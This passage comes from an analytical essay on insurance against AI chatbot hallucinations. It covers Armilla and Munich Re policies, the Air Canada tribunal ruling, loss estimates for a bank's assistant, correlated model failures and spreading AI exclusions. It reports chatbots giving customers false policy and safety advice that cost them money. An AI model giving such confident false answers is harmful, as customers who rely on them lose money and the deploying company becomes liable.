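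Its current examples also differ. In one, a purchasing agent's order accuracy falls below a "Model Metric" named in the policy, and clients claim their extra costs. In another, which mentions no metric or fall in accuracy, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer doesn't offer, and the insurance pays for the resulting settlement. However, Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* still describes errors and hallucinations as examples of "AI model underperformance".

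Armilla cautions that cover depends on the wording of the issued policy. The bank should therefore ask whether its assistant would have a Model Metric and, if so, whether one false answer could lead to a payment while the assistant still met that metric.

The warranty is clearer, because it pays when a product misses a threshold in the vendor's contract. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* gives the example of a chatbot vendor that serves law firms and financial institutions and guarantees "minimal hallucinations". For that phrase to be useful in a contract, the contract would have to specify a numerical threshold, its denominator and a test method.

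### The Air Canada ruling

One wrong answer can make a company liable even if its chatbot has not become less accurate. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer who had booked flights after a death in the family. The chatbot had said he could apply for the airline's bereavement discount after travelling, which was not the airline's policy. CSIS puts the cost at 812 Canadian dollars.

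The customer had relied on one false answer from Air Canada's chatbot and lost money. He didn't have to show that the chatbot was often wrong or had got worse. Armilla said in 2025 that its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot was found to have performed worse than expected. If the chatbot had always made this kind of error at the same low rate, Air Canada would still have owed the money but might have had no cover.

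The bank could be in the same position. Suppose its assistant's hallucination rate falls from 3% to 1% after the January audit, and the assistant then tells a customer that reporting a stolen card can wait until they get home, and the customer loses $5,000. The audit and every later test would show that the assistant was improving, so a policy that paid only for declining accuracy would not pay. A policy that covered each error would pay, but its price would have to reflect the 500 wrong answers the assistant would still give each month.

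A small claim like Air Canada's may also fall below the policy's deductible, the part of a loss that the insured company pays itself. Repeated errors are the greater danger. Munich Re's *aiSure* explains that an AI system will keep making the same mistake until someone finds and corrects it, so many small losses can lead to a class action.

An audit may still matter in such a case, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A record of quarterly audits might help the bank show that it had taken care. But if the January report had listed the same false advice about stolen cards and nobody had fixed it, the report would help the customer instead.

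### What the audit leaves out of the price

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the average loss it expects to pay:

expected loss = answers × error rate × chance that an error causes a paid loss × size of the loss

The bank's assistant gives 600,000 answers a year. At the measured rate of 3%, 18,000 are wrong, with a confidence interval of about 10,000 to 31,000. The audit provides no evidence about the last two terms. Its severity grades describe what could happen if a customer acted on a reply, but they don't measure how many customers do so, discover the error, complain and receive money.

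An insurer could fill the gap with assumptions like these:

| Severity | Errors in the audit | Wrong answers a year | Assumed chance of a paid loss | Assumed average payment | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5 | 7,500 | 0% | None | $0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 6,000 | 1% | $40 | $2,400 |
| Severe | 3 | 4,500 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $45,000 |
| All | 12 | 18,000 | | | $47,400 |

Severe errors account for 95% of the expected loss, but the estimate of how common they are is based on three replies. The 95% confidence interval for severe errors runs from about 1,500 to 13,000 a year, which would put their expected cost between $15,000 and $131,000. The assumptions matter even more. If 5% of severe errors led to a payment instead of 0.5%, the cost would rise from $45,000 to $450,000, and the audit provides no evidence about which rate is closer to the truth. The bank's own records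 of complaints and refunds would probably improve the estimate more than another 400 graded replies.

Published losses give insurers little help in estimating the typical loss from a hallucination. CSIS lists payments and claims ranging from Air Canada's 812 Canadian dollars to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and attributes them all to AI systems confidently generating false content. That is misleading, because the Anthropic case was about pirated books and another was a deepfake fraud. A third, a $110 million defamation claim over Google's AI search summaries, does concern false statements, but that figure is only the amount requested. The wide range shows how little insurers know about typical losses, but it exaggerates how much losses from hallucinations vary.

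The average also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. An expected loss of $47,400 a year could mean a steady flow of refunds or a 1% chance each year of a $4.74 million class action. An insurer would charge more for the second because it has to hold money in reserve for a bad year.

### When many clients use one model

Insurance works best when clients have losses at different times. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 2% chance of a $500,000 loss in any year. Expected losses are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay between $5 million and $15 million in almost every year. If all the clients use the same model and a fault in it affects all of them at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $500 million in the remaining year. The average is still $10 million a year, but premiums of that amount would not keep the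 insurer solvent.

Researchers disagree about how independent hallucination losses are across companies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) places hallucination in its most insurable group of AI risks and says that events in this group are often independent from one deployment to another. CSIS warns that a single defect in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies. Which view is right probably depends on the cause of the error. An outdated fee sheet affects one bank, while a model update that makes assistants ignore exceptions in small print could affect every bank that uses the model.

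A hallucination audit can help with this if it records the cause of each error. An insurer could then see how many of the 12 wrong answers came from the bank's documents and how many from the rented model, and check how many of its other clients use that model. The audit would not reveal faults that a future update might introduce. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes another kind of correlated failure, which arises when many AI agents interact. Testing one product in isolation would not reveal that either.

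Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* suggests that an insurer could respond to changes in a rented model by raising the fee, adjusting the threshold or pausing the cover when it detects or expects a significant decline in performance. A pause limits the insurer's losses, but the bank would lose its protection just when wrong answers were becoming more common. The bank should at least insist on notice of a pause, so that it can switch off the assistant.

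Insurers can also limit what they pay for related claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, discuss a report's prediction that insurers will strengthen aggregation clauses, which treat claims with a common cause as one. If the assistant gave 200 customers the same wrong advice, the bank might pay one deductible instead of 200, but a single limit would apply to all the claims.

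### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Many companies have assumed that their existing business insurance covers AI errors because it doesn't mention them, but insurers have started to change the wording. In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that form CG 40 47 removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The definition includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, such as text, so the bank's assistant would qualify.

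That form applies to general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A customer who pays an unexpected fee has suffered none of these. An exclusion in the bank's professional liability policy would matter more, because such policies are the usual cover for bad advice and other errors in a service.

The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed much broader wording, which according to CSIS would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including a product or service that incorporates the technology. If a bank employee quoted the wrong fee and the customer alleged that the figure came from the bank's AI assistant, the insurer could refuse the claim. In *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*, Armilla advises companies to ask whether their policy defines how to decide that AI caused a loss or leaves that decision to the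 insurer. Armilla sells alternative coverage, but the question is still sensible.

Some policies cover AI-related losses but cap the payout. A broker at Lockton told the Financial Times that a general policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities.

By autumn 2026, exclusions were spreading, but it was hard to tell how far. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 exclusion records in force in August and found no product from a state-licensed insurer to replace the lost cover. Even if each record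 is one policy, that is probably a small part of the American market. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients hadn't checked.

Dedicated cover was growing at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found eight products that explicitly covered hallucination, more than for any other AI risk it examined. The study relied on insurers' public descriptions of their products, so it doesn't establish that all eight would pay for a wrong answer about a fee.

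### The case for and against broad exclusions

Insurers argue that they can't price a risk without information about it. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that their views on AI were based mostly on opinion rather than data, partly because insurers often don't know how their clients use it. Lyons adds that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims before anyone notices. Insurers can charge for that risk by excluding AI from ordinary policies and covering it separately, as they did with cyberattacks. In February, Armilla and Chaucer launched a joint product based on this principle, with separate limits for AI and cyber losses and rules agreed in advance for claims that involve both (Armilla, 2026).

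Marsh, a large insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Another Marsh executive, Nick Studer, argued that it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available. CSIS argues more broadly that companies will avoid using AI if they can't insure it.

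The shortage of claims supports both sides, since it suggests that losses have been small so far but also leaves insurers with little data for setting prices. Studer's objection is stronger, especially against wording like Berkley's. If a bank employee uses AI to look up a fee and gives the customer the wrong figure, the harm is the same as if the employee had misread a printed sheet, so it makes little sense to insure only one of these mistakes.

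A good hallucination audit weakens the argument that insurers can't assess the risk, at least for one product over a limited period. It does little about correlated losses, where one fault affects many clients at once. An insurer could reasonably cover tested products up to a modest limit and exclude those losses, but the bank would then have no cover for its share of a widespread failure.

### Whether tests have changed premiums or claims

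There is no public evidence that a hallucination test has changed what anyone pays for insurance or decided whether an insurer paid a claim. Insurers say that tests affect their prices. Armilla says its underwriters price each system from a technical review, and Munich Re says the premium depends on the model's quality. But neither has published premiums for two similar products with different hallucination rates, or for one product before and after its rate improved. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive said only that products that pass its audit could get better terms.

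The ElevenLabs policy shows that certification can help a company obtain cover, but not whether fewer hallucinations would have lowered the premium or more would have led the insurer to refuse cover.

The evidence on claims comes from other kinds of AI. Besides the fraud-detection case, Berger described a client whose data changed and who lost money on automated decisions during the months it took to restore the model's performance. These cases show that measured performance can lead to a claim, but neither involved a chatbot making false statements.

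Cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that insurers will demand rigorous tests. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of on their clients' security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. If AI insurers compete in the same way, an insurer that insisted on 3,000 graded replies could lose the bank's business to a competitor that accepted a certificate.
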